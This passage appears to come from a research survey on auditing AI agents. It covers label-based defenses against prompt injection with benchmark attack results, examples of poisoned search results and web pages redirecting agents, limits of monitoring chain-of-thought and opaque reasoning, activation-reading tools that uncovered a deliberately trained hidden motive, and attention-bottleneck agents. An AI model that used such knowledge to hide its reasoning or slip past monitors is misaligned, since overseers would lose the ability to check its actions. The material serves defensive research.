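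The tracking itself can also fail. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a leak in CaMeL through a branch that the program does not take. Suppose a plan sets two variables, `tmp` and `rich`, to true. If a secret account balance exceeds a threshold, the plan sets `tmp` to false. If `tmp` is still true, it then sets `rich` to false. For a high balance, the plan skips this last assignment. CaMeL raises a label only when an assignment runs, so `rich` keeps its public label even though its value now reveals that the balance exceeds the threshold. The plan can then send an email whenever `rich` is true.

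Garby and colleagues instead prove noninterference for a small programming language for agents, including agents that write and run their own code. The proof is machine-checked and covers every program in the language, but it does not rule out information leaking through whether a program finishes. Developers can relabel data only with an explicit command, which a reviewer can find in the code.

### The cost in completed tasks

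Researchers have tested both systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. It also contains injection tasks, in which an attacker plants text to make the agent act on the attacker's behalf. Costa and colleagues paired each user task with every injection task in the same setting. They labeled a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it. This guaranteed that the labels were correct for the benchmark, but a real operator would have to label data without knowing where attacks will come from.

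With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks switched off. With the checks on, Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks after reviewing the benchmark's verdicts by hand. These are the percentages of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
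| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Adding labels and checks to the basic agent lowers average task completion across the four settings from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raises it to 50%. Some of the remaining loss is intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids for untrusted files. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%, so part of the loss should shrink as models improve.

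Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that agents with CaMeL perform comparably on AgentDojo tasks to agents without it. But when *SecureClaw* (2026) reran the released code, none of 629 attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for the system that *SecureClaw* proposes. The rerun used an adapter to connect CaMeL to the benchmark, which may have caused some of the failures. CaMeL's policy checks may be another reason, since switching them on halved the number of tasks it completed in banking tests by Garby and colleagues.

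In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object to benchmark comparisons between agents with and without labels, because benchmarks let agents without labels act freely. In real use, those agents usually ask a person to approve every consequential action, while an agent with labels needs to ask only when a call fails the policy check. On AgentDojo, basic label tracking reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks. Their agent, Prudentia, which knows the labels and policies when it plans, reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES.

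Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. The software then relabels the email as trusted, so an auditor can no longer tell from the actions' labels that an outside email prompted them. The auditor also needs a record of the endorsement.

### When everything carries every label

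Under the conservative rule, each new source can add restrictions to the context, and nothing removes them. Researchers call this label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the end state, where "every piece of data is labeled as 'everything'". Such a label is still correct, but an auditor can't use it to trace where an action came from.

Dividing the work among several agents slows the spread of labels. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents without any language model. They generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each, marked some calls as sensitive and measured the share of calls that introduced or ran under a sensitive label. With five agents and four sensitive calls per task, passing everything through a central coordinator added about 5 percentage points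 to that share, compared with direct links between the agents that needed each other's results. Using more agents lowered the share, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them, but more agents also meant more connections to monitor. No arrangement stopped the spread, and some was inevitable because the simulation has no way to remove a label. The useful result is how much the arrangement matters.

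To avoid over-labeling, the software has to leave out the labels of inputs that did not influence the output. Identifying those inputs brings back the question of faithfulness, which labeling was supposed to avoid. Costa and colleagues mention a method that finds a subset of the context that seems to have influenced the answer, generates the answer again from that subset alone, and attaches only the subset's labels to the new answer. This is again a selector and a predictor, so the choice of subset can still reveal something about the excluded text.

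In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate from attention weights which inputs a model used. They studied programs that insert values such as a query or a document into a prompt, and found that 12% to 14% of the values had no visible effect on the output. They also prove that attention weights alone can't show whether an input was used. A model can attend heavily to an input and then cancel its effect, or give almost no attention to an input that would reverse the answer if it were changed. Their tool therefore learns from labeled examples which patterns of attention indicate use, and sets its threshold so that it misses at most a chosen share of the inputs that were used.

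With a target of 1%, *Sightline* removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. It removed half of them with a target of 5% in replays of an agent under attack on AgentDojo. A policy that blocks consequential calls with untrusted labels would still have stopped all 34 calls that carried out an attack. But the 1% is an average over new cases that resemble the ones used for calibration, and an attacker can look for unusual ones. The examples also came from three language models that judged whether an output visibly reflected an input, which does not measure influence. A conservative label may include too many sources, but a finer one will sometimes omit the source that decided the outcome, and the record will not show that it is missing.

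### Paraphrase, redirected choices and memory

Simpler trackers search an agent's output for text from a source. Cai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, give three examples where that fails:

- A web page tells a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its memo, but in polished language. The diagnosis and treatment appear in the memo without any sentence from the note.
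- A poisoned search result says that all results must go to an outside address before any code runs. The agent sends its research there instead of running code. The search result has changed which tool the agent calls, and its wording need not appear in the call.
- An agent stores a confidential revenue forecast in its memory on one day and uses it in a report three days later, in a new session.

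In the first two cases, a conservative label would still reach the final call if the source was in the model's context, because the label doesn't depend on wording. In the third, it would reach that call only if the software had saved the label with the stored forecast.

Cai and colleagues propose NeuroTaint, a tool that examines an agent's run after it ends. It saves source tags with anything the agent stores, so that it can link sessions. For each consequential call, it looks first for a random code it planted in the source, then for text the call shares with the source, then for similar meaning in all or part of the source. If it finds none of these, it asks another language model to predict whether the agent would still have made the call with neutral text in place of the source. That model also gives a confidence score for its own prediction.

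To test it, they built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, the source is meant to affect the final call, and in the other half the source and the call are both present but unconnected. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 connections, including 37 of the 40 in which the source only changed the agent's choice of action, and raised 16 false alarms. A baseline modeled on FIDES found 108 connections and raised 106 false alarms.

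This comparison is weak evidence about how well FIDES works as a defense. The baseline only checks for a known path from a source to a consequential call and doesn't hide data or block anything. It flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. Its F1 score was 0.52, while a rule that flags every scenario would get 0.67. A fully conservative tracker would behave much like that rule, with no missed connections and a false alarm for every unconnected pair.

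Fourteen of the unconnected scenarios had a final call on the same topic as the source, and NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14. It can therefore detect that an output resembles a source, but can't reliably determine whether the output came from it. The scenario labels also reflect what the designers intended. Two of the researchers checked them by reading the scenarios and sample runs, but did not measure what influenced the agent. When Cai and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to run the agents, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 94% to 55%. They attribute this to the stronger model often refusing the suspicious step, which left no connection to find.

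### Knowledge without a label

All of these systems label data that enters during a run. The model's weights carry no label, and Costa and colleagues assume the model is trusted and public. If a model memorized a private document or a false claim during training, anything it writes from that memory in a clean context counts as trusted and public. Under the conservative rule, the refusal for order 44119 would carry the same label whether the model applied the policy or produced the 14-day figure from a pattern learned in training. Labels limit which recorded sources could have influenced an action, but they don't show which of them did.

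Costa and colleagues saw agents fill such gaps by guessing. They tested a planner that hides all untrusted data and has no way to inspect it, which should make tasks that depend on this data impossible. The planner still completed some of them. The reasons included flaws in the benchmark's scoring and tasks where doing nothing was correct, but sometimes the model guessed the right arguments.

In one banking task, the user asked FIDES to change the account password if there was a suspicious transaction. The planner hid the untrusted payment descriptions from the model and showed it only amounts and dates. The model decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. The labels correctly ruled out the hidden descriptions as an influence on that decision. But the model relied on the idea that a large payment is suspicious, which came from its training and had no label.

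## Measurements: how much reasoning fits between readable steps

A complete list of what an agent read doesn't show what the agent inferred from it. If the refund agent writes that order 44119 is 20 days old and that the limit is 14 days, an auditor can check both statements against the files. If the agent refuses the refund without writing down its reasoning, the auditor has only the files and the refusal. How much reasoning an agent can do without writing any of it down depends partly on the model's architecture. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), from Google DeepMind, presents a way to calculate an upper limit. It defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can perform without an intermediate step that people can read.

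### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a model's whole run as a circuit, a diagram in which simple operations feed into one another. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a function to one number. The calculation has three steps:

1. Mark the nodes in the diagram that people can read. These include the input, the final output and, for most language models, every token the model writes.
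2. From each readable node, trace back through the operations that produced it, stopping at any other readable node.
3. Count the operations along the longest such chain.

The opaque serial depth is max_u Depth(f_u), where f_u is the function that produces readable node u from the readable nodes before it. Depth(f_u) is the length of the longest chain in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes f_u. Without a limit on size, a giant table of stored answers would make any computation look shallow. Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a large network in practice, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the depth of one circuit that they know computes the function, which gives an upper bound.

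Operations that can run at the same time count as one round. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, since a circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums. Adding n numbers takes about log2(n) rounds.

Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes 2 steps. The second layer multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function again, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps. The output layer multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes 1 + 2 = 3 steps. The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

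Suppose a developer runs this network 100 times in a row, with each pass starting from the result of the last. In one version, the network turns each result into a readable token and starts the next pass from that token alone. The longest unreadable chain is still 9 steps (ignoring the choice of the token), and an auditor can read 99 intermediate results. A second version does the same amount of computation but feeds the network's internal numbers straight back in and writes a token only at the end. The chain is now up to 900 steps long, and the auditor has nothing to read before the end.

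In each pass, a real language model can use internal results from earlier passes as well as the written tokens. But in a standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer can use only what the layers below it computed. A series of reasoning steps that avoids the written tokens can therefore only go up through the layers, and it ends at the top one. To continue reasoning from that result, the model has to write a token and read it again, so long step-by-step reasoning has to pass through the chain of thought, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer.

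For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on depth ranging from 4,490 steps for the smallest (1 billion parameters) to 11,662 for the largest (27 billion). The largest model's bound is 11,322 + 20 log2(T), where T is the number of tokens in the text, so doubling the text's length adds only 20 steps.

### One model, two depths

DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in 2026, produces text differently. It starts with a block of random tokens, called a canvas, and revises the whole canvas up to 48 times before moving on to the next block. Each revision passes two things to the next: the current tokens, and a list of numbers for each position that blends the tokens the model considers likely there. People can read the tokens but not the blends. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated its depth under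 both assumptions and compared it with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model it was adapted from:

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read the states between revisions | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

The last figure assumes the model makes all 48 revisions. It usually stops after 12 to 16, so its usual depth would be about a third as large. Small differences between such bounds mean little. The same software gives Gemma 4 31B a bound of 13,750, much lower than the 26B model's, although the 31B model has more parameters.

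DiffusionGemma could be about as transparent as an ordinary model or far less so, depending on the blends. To test how much information the model needs from them, Engels and colleagues kept only the tokens with a probability above 3% at each position and flattened the rest. Performance on programming, mathematics and science tests stayed the same. They then ran the model on 800 real user prompts and looked at which tokens passed this threshold. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled a token that ended up at that position or within ten positions of it. Most of what passes between revisions therefore seems to be guesses about the final text.

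This is good evidence that people can read most of the intermediate states, but some tokens fit no category and could still affect the answer. The final text can also omit a step that the model needed. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the next numbers, and then replaced it. An auditor would find that 3 only in a saved copy of the intermediate canvases.

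Engels and colleagues also gave DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 tests in which a second model tries to infer facts about a model's reasoning from its text, such as whether a change to the prompt affected the answer. The two models did about equally well. But DiffusionGemma's answers ran over many canvases, which it produces one after another, much as an ordinary model produces tokens, so the tests show little about what happens within one canvas. They warn that future models could have less readable states, for example after much training with outcome-only rewards.

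### What counts as readable

Whoever applies the definition of opaque serial depth must decide which nodes count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. An auditor can test whether people, or a model standing in for them, can answer questions about the audited model's reasoning from a node's contents. Or the auditor can look at what training optimized the node to do. Text from a model that learned to imitate human writing probably means roughly what it appears to mean, but this argument weakens as other training goals influence the model more.

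Researchers at Redwood Research turned the second suggestion into a rule, which they first published on their blog in September 2026. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a node as readable only under these conditions:

- The model learned in pre-training to produce human-understandable material at that node, such as text, code or images.
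- Practically everything the node can output has a meaning from that training. New symbols and blends of tokens don't qualify.
- Developers haven't changed the model so that it treats the output as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its internal state.

They add that training must not pass gradients (the signals used to adjust each weight) back through the node, because that could turn the output into a code people can't read. Developers can check all of this before training starts if they have the architecture and the training plan. Under this rule, DiffusionGemma has high depth because its blends aren't tokens. Sheffield and colleagues think the tests by Engels and colleagues are worthwhile but expect such methods to work less well on larger models.

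They also give a rough formula for a standard transformer, L × (4⌈log2 d⌉ + ⌈log2 S⌉ + 17), where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the internal lists of numbers and S is the length of the text. The brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, lists of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. If the model runs all its layers twice before each token, the depth doubles to 9,840. If it reasons for 1,000 passes by feeding its internal state back in, the depth is about 4.9 million. (These figures aren't comparable with those for Gemma, because Sheffield and colleagues allow different basic operations.)

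Under this rule, a long agent run is no deeper than a single pass if the agent's notes, messages and memories are all text. Depth grows if the agent saves internal states and reads them back later, or if several agents exchange such states. A hidden vector that a model uses as a lookup query is not a readable step either.

A rule that developers can apply in advance can't account for what happens to the text later. Sheffield and colleagues still count a model's written reasoning as readable if reinforcement learning makes it garbled. They propose tracking depth alongside direct tests of whether people can follow the reasoning.

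### Harder problems without written steps

The results of those direct tests have become more worrying. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say some are weakening faster than they expected.

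One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning on hard problems. AISI measured how hard a math problem models could solve without written steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Models that AISI tested earlier could only solve problems estimated to take at most about 6 minutes. Anthropic found a similar change in its own models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

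Greater depth may explain part of this. Sheffield and colleagues cite press reports that GPT-6 Astra may loop through some of its layers, and a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They think it could still be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it, which may have been shallower than GPT-4. But models can also improve without becoming deeper. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Jeffrey Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning without written steps improves as models get better at predicting text in pre-training, and also with some changes in architecture. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

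This is possible because opaque serial depth limits only how many steps can follow one another, not how much knowledge a model stores or how much it computes in parallel. A model that has memorized a result can recall it in a few steps instead of deriving it, and the refund agent needs very little depth to produce a 14-day limit from its weights. A circuit can find the largest of 1,024 numbers in ten rounds of pairwise comparisons, so an agent could score 1,024 customer records at once, choose one and write down only its choice.

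Many decisions also need far fewer steps than a bound of several thousand allows. Comparing an order's age with a refund period is much easier than a 40-minute mathematics problem. The bound can rule out very long unwritten reasoning, but it can't show that the refund agent wrote down the reason for its refusal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that even when reasoning passes through a token, the token captures only part of the model's state at that moment and need not explain the method.

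A high depth isn't always a reason for concern. Sheffield and colleagues found an unusually high depth per layer in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which they attribute to a long series of operations that each involve very little computation. They consider this a flaw in their definition of depth.

### Translating internal activity into text

If models write less of their reasoning down, auditors could try to read it from activations, the numbers a model computes internally. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model to do this. One copy describes an activation h in words, and the other reconstructs h from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for reducing the squared difference between h and its reconstruction. The reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variation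 in the activations.

Nothing in the objective requires readable descriptions, so the two copies could develop a code that people can't understand. Training a selector and a predictor together has the same weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on ordinary summaries of text and penalize the describing copy for drifting too far. They find this is enough to keep the descriptions readable.

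Researchers tested whether a description reflects something the model uses by changing one. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme, and the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit words in the description with mouse words, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's internal state. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". Such changes worked about half the time, so the description had only partly captured something that influenced the output.

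The method also helped auditors find a hidden motive that Anthropic had deliberately trained into a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an automated auditor using these descriptions found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% with other tools and no access to the training data.

The errors are a particular problem for auditing what an agent read. The descriptions usually have the right theme but can include invented details. For a text about a royal dynasty, for example, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. An auditor could therefore learn that the refund agent was considering refund periods, but couldn't trust a description that named a specific file or a 14-day limit. The auditor can check whether the file was in the context, but checking whether the model relied on it is much harder. Anthropic looks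 for repeated themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. Each description also takes hundreds of tokens to produce, so describing the activations at every token of a long run would take too much compute.

Researchers are still improving these tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present preliminary results for a kind of tool that takes less compute and reads individual concepts from a model's middle layers. They report that their version finds the intermediate results of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that tools for translating activations into text were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic uses in production, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

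## Experiments: agents that act only on what their attention selects

If the part of an agent that makes decisions received only a small, recorded share of the input, auditors would have less need to interpret activations. In 2019 and 2020, three research groups built agents on this principle, mostly for simple video games and mazes. Researchers working on later attention-bottleneck agents build on these designs or compare their own agents with them.

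### A weighted average of the screen

At DeepMind, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built an agent that plays Atari games through attention. It has a vision network, which processes the picture, and a deciding network, which chooses the actions and remembers earlier steps. At each step:

1. The vision network turns the frame of 210 × 160 pixels into a grid of 27 × 20 locations with 128 numbers at each. Eight of these numbers form the location's key K, and the other 120 form its value V. The agent adds the same 64 numbers, which encode the location's position, to both.
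2. The deciding network produces four queries from its memory of the previous step.
3. For each query q, the agent compares q with the key at every location (i, j) and turns the matches into attention weights.
4. It adds up the values, multiplied by these weights, to get an answer a.
5. The deciding network receives the four answers, along with the queries, its last action and its last reward, and chooses the next action.

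The formulas for steps 3 and 4 are

A_ij = exp(q·K_ij) / Σ_i′j′ exp(q·K_i′j′)

a = Σ_ij A_ij V_ij

The four answers contain 736 numbers in total, about 1% as many as the vision network outputs. Adding up the values also removes the picture's layout, so only the position numbers give the deciding network information about where something is.

Suppose a grid has only three locations. The first number in each key measures how much the location looks like a ball, and the second shows whether it is at the left edge. The query (4, 0) then searches for a ball anywhere:

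| Location | Key | Match q·K | Weight | Horizontal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | (1, 0) | 4 | 0.936 | 10 |
| Left wall | (0.25, 1) | 1 | 0.047 | 2 |
| Empty space | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.017 | 20 |

If the value is the horizontal position, the answer is about 9.8. The ball's true position is 10, and the difference comes from the other two locations. The query (0, 4) would instead return whatever is at the left edge.

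Mott and colleagues trained the agent separately on each of 57 Atari games and compared it with two agents that have no bottleneck and a deeper vision network. On their scale, 100% is the score of a human player:

| Agent | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Attention bottleneck | 407.1% | 1,649.0% |
| No bottleneck, no memory | 284.5% | 1,479.5% |
| No bottleneck, with memory | 45.0% | 1,222.0% |

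The agent without memory is the more useful comparison, because the agent with memory failed at many games that the other played well, such as Pong (2% against 118%). The bottleneck helped in some games but not in others. The attention agent scored 547% in Seaquest, against 9% for the agent without memory, but it did far worse than that agent in Chopper Command (12% against 5,885%) and Tennis (1% against 307%).

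The agent benefits from writing its own queries. Its median score on seven games was 541%, compared with 275% for a version whose queries never change, although the fixed version was far better at Seaquest and equally good at Enduro. Changing the queries also makes the maps harder to interpret, because the same frame can produce different maps depending on what is in the agent's memory.

### Tests of the attention maps

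Mott and colleagues tested whether the bright areas on an attention map caused the agent's actions, which a high score doesn't show. In Seaquest, where the player shoots at fish, they added an extra fish to the image the agent received but not to the game itself. The fish came from the left at the start of the game, which never happened in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved toward it and fired. The shot couldn't hit anything in the game, so the fish stayed in the image, and the agent turned back and fired again.

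The added pixels clearly caused these shots. But this is a single example with a conspicuous object, and it doesn't show that the dark areas of the map had no influence.

Mott and colleagues also blurred one small spot of a frame at a time and measured how much the agent's outputs changed. In Ms. Pac-Man, the spots that most affected the choice of action were close to the player and matched one of the four attention maps. Another map followed the paths ahead, but blurring spots on those paths mainly changed the agent's estimate of its future score. This estimate is used to train the agent and not to choose its moves, so an auditor could be wrong to read that map as the plan behind the next move.

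Some attention maps highlight empty places. In Space Invaders, the agent keeps its attention on a spot on each side of its ship and dodges when a bullet crosses one of them. While both spots are empty, the agent is using the information that nothing is there. Methods that look for influential objects can miss this.

Soft attention gives every location some weight, so Mott and colleagues checked whether the agent depended on the faint areas. They set every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and let the trained agent play on. In the example with three locations, only the ball would remain, and the answer would be exactly 10. They ran each version 15 times on four games:

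| Game | Score with the cut-off, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

They conclude that performance does not degrade. The results fit that conclusion, but they are too noisy to rule out a one-fifth drop in performance in Breakout or Ms. Pac-Man.

The faint areas of a map can together supply most of the answer because there are so many of them. If one of the 540 locations had a weight of 0.2 and the others had about 0.0015 each, the map would show a single bright spot, but the dark area would supply 80% of the answer. Mott and colleagues found that some of the agent's maps are sharply focused and others diffuse. They note that a diffuse query need not blur everything together, since different locations can use different parts of the answer. Hard selection would remove the doubt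 about what the faint areas contribute, because it gives discarded locations a weight of exactly zero.

### What a bright spot can contain

Even an exact cut-off would apply to grid locations, not pixels. The vision network uses convolution, which computes each output from a small window of the picture, and these windows overlap. After two such layers, each location depends on an area of 20 × 20 pixels. A third layer combines each location with its neighbors, widening the area to 36 × 36 pixels. This layer also has a memory, so information can travel one location further at every step. Within about 26 steps, something at one edge of the screen could affect any location in the grid.

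The maps are an incomplete record because the vision network's memory takes in the whole frame before attention applies. An object could appear in a corner that no map highlights, enter this memory, and reach the deciding network later through a highlighted area elsewhere. An auditor could account for the deciding network's own memory of earlier answers by saving every earlier map, but even the full series would not show where the information about that object came from.

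Overlapping windows also put the highlights in the wrong place. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (Pham and Cangelosi, 2025) found that in Space Invaders, one of the maps from Mott and colleagues' agent marks the enemies too far to the upper left and another too far to the lower left. Pham and Cangelosi's agent starts with windows that don't overlap, so each location covers its own block of pixels. It then applies a single attention map, and uses overlapping windows only after that. Across 57 Atari games, it scored about as well as a version with overlapping windows throughout.

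Pham and Cangelosi judged the maps by looking at them, because no standard test of interpretability exists. Their design makes the positions on the map more accurate, but it multiplies the features at each location by an attention weight without adding the locations together, so later layers still receive every location. Those layers could amplify features that a low weight had reduced.

### Ten positions and no pixels

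Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, used hard selection instead. Their agent, built at Google, plays a car-racing game and a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs. It works as follows:

1. The agent shrinks each frame to 96 × 96 pixels and cuts it into 529 overlapping patches of 7 × 7 pixels.
2. Each patch distributes one vote among all the patches, including itself.
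3. The agent adds up the votes for each patch and keeps the K patches with the most votes. Tang and colleagues set K to 10.
4. A small network with memory, the controller, receives information about these patches and chooses the action.

The votes come from an attention calculation:

A = softmax( (XW_k)(XW_q)ᵀ / √147 )

Each row of X contains the 147 color values of one patch, and training adjusts the matrices W_k and W_q. Row i of A contains the shares of patch i's vote that go to each patch, and the sum of column j is the total vote for patch j.

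Ordinary training methods, which rely on small, smooth changes, are hard to apply to a choice of exactly ten patches. Tang and colleagues therefore used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variants of the agent and builds on the best. This was feasible because the agent has only 3,667 adjustable numbers. The agent averaged 914 ± 15 points in the driving game, where 900 counts as solved, and 1,125 ± 589 in Doom, where 750 counts as solved. An earlier agent with 4.7 million adjustable numbers scored 906 and 1,092.

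The controller receives only the row and column of each chosen patch's center, and none of the patch's pixels. The design would also allow features such as a patch's colors, but Tang and colleagues chose positions for simplicity. The controller therefore receives no information beyond which patches were selected. An auditor who looks at the ten highlighted patches may see fireballs, but the controller has received only 20 coordinates, with nothing to identify the patches as fireballs.

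This works because the two parts evolve together. The voting part learns to pick patches that contain fire, and the controller learns to treat the positions it receives as dangerous. Jethani and colleagues proved that jointly trained selectors can encode the answer in their choices, and this design openly relies on such a code. An ordered choice of ten patches out of 529 can carry about 90 bits, so the voting part could in principle make the decision itself and signal it to the controller.

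Hard selection ensures that the controller receives nothing directly from the other 519 patches, but they still affect which patches win. Suppose there are three patches and the agent keeps one:

| | Votes for patch 1 | Votes for patch 2 | Votes for patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From patch 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| From patch 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| From patch 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Total | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

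Patch 1 wins. Suppose the pixels in patch 3 change so that its votes become 0.05 for patch 1, 0.85 for patch 2 and 0.10 for itself, while the other patches' votes stay the same. The totals become 0.95, 1.75 and 0.30, so patch 2 wins. The controller receives a different position and may act differently, even though patch 3 does not appear in the record either time.

Tang and colleagues altered the games without retraining the agents, and many irrelevant changes had little effect on their agent. When they changed the colors of the road and grass in the driving game, their agent still scored 866, while the agent with 4.7 million adjustable numbers fell from 901 to 655. With a different floor texture in Doom, their agent scored 1,120, while the larger one fell from 959 to 218. This is better evidence than the maps that their agent ignores these features, because it comes from changing the input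 and measuring the effect.

Other changes showed the limits of the maps. When Tang and colleagues added a second, fake lane beside the road, the agent crossed over and drove on it. They also trained a new agent from scratch with the background replaced by random noise. It selected only patches of noise, yet it scored 577 ± 243. They call its strategy "noise-avoiding". The controller apparently used the positions of the noise to work out where the road was not, and steered by the gaps. A record of the selected patches would therefore wrongly suggest that the road played no part in the driving.

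Echchahed and Castro (2025) refer to this work in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* when they note that attention-based agents in general may do badly in new settings or with heavy distraction.

*Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (Pinto, 2025) builds directly on the patch-based agent. Its agent first divides the picture into regions of similar color, and the controller receives only the position of one region. The agent has 1,406 adjustable parameters and scored 910 in the driving game, compared with 889 for the patch-based agent after equal training. The two performed about equally well in Doom. Pinto explains that the selector and controller reach an implicit "agreement". If the selector always picks the same kind of region, the controller doesn't need an input identifying it.

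Pinto's agent ignores the fireballs in Doom. It watches the rightmost monster and moves from side to side, which works because the monsters aim at the player's current position. Since the patch-based agent scored no better, Pinto suspects that the patch-based agent's controller may also ignore the fireball positions it receives. If so, the highlighted fireballs show what the controller had access to, but not what it used. A researcher could test this by feeding the controller false fireball positions and checking whether it still dodges in the same rhythm.

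### Deciding to look before seeing

Both the Atari agent and the patch-based agent process the whole picture before they select from it, so a selection can reveal something about the parts it leaves out. Goyal, Bengio and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem in *The Variational Bandwidth Bottleneck* by making the agent decide, before it sees anything, whether to look.

They divide the input in two. The agent always receives the standard input S, such as its view of a maze. The privileged input G costs something to get, such as the location of the goal, a message from another agent or the result of a long calculation. At each step:

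1. A small network calculates a probability from S alone.
2. The agent makes a random draw with this probability to decide whether to read G.
3. If the draw says yes, the agent computes a summary Z from S and G. If it says no, the agent fills Z with random numbers that contain no information about G.
4. The agent chooses its action from S and Z.

Training maximizes

J = E[r] − β I(Z; G | S)

Here E[r] is the expected reward, I(Z; G | S) is the amount of information that Z carries about G beyond what S reveals, and β sets how heavily that information is penalized. The exact amount is hard to compute, so Goyal and colleagues use an upper bound, the average of D_KL(p(Z|s,g) ‖ r(Z)). The KL divergence measures how far the distribution of Z for given inputs s and g is from r(Z), the fixed distribution that supplies the random numbers.

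Suppose the agent stands at a fork where one path leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing. Without knowing where the goal is, it expects a reward of 0.5. Reading the goal's location gives it one bit of information. If each bit it reads reduces its reward by 0.1, reading and then choosing correctly yields 0.9, so the agent should read the location. It should not do so in a corridor with only one way forward, where the same information is worth nothing.

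The trained agents behaved roughly like this. In a maze where they could call a costly planning program, 72% of the calls came near junctions and 28% in hallways. In another test, Goyal and colleagues trained agents on mazes with two rooms and tested them on larger ones. They compared their agent with InfoBot, which always reads the goal's location but compresses it, and with an agent for which looking is an ordinary action that costs a small fee:

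| Agent | Success with 6 rooms | Success with 12 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Variational bandwidth bottleneck | 82% | 60% |
| InfoBot | 72% | 55% |
| Small fee for each look | 57% | 43% |

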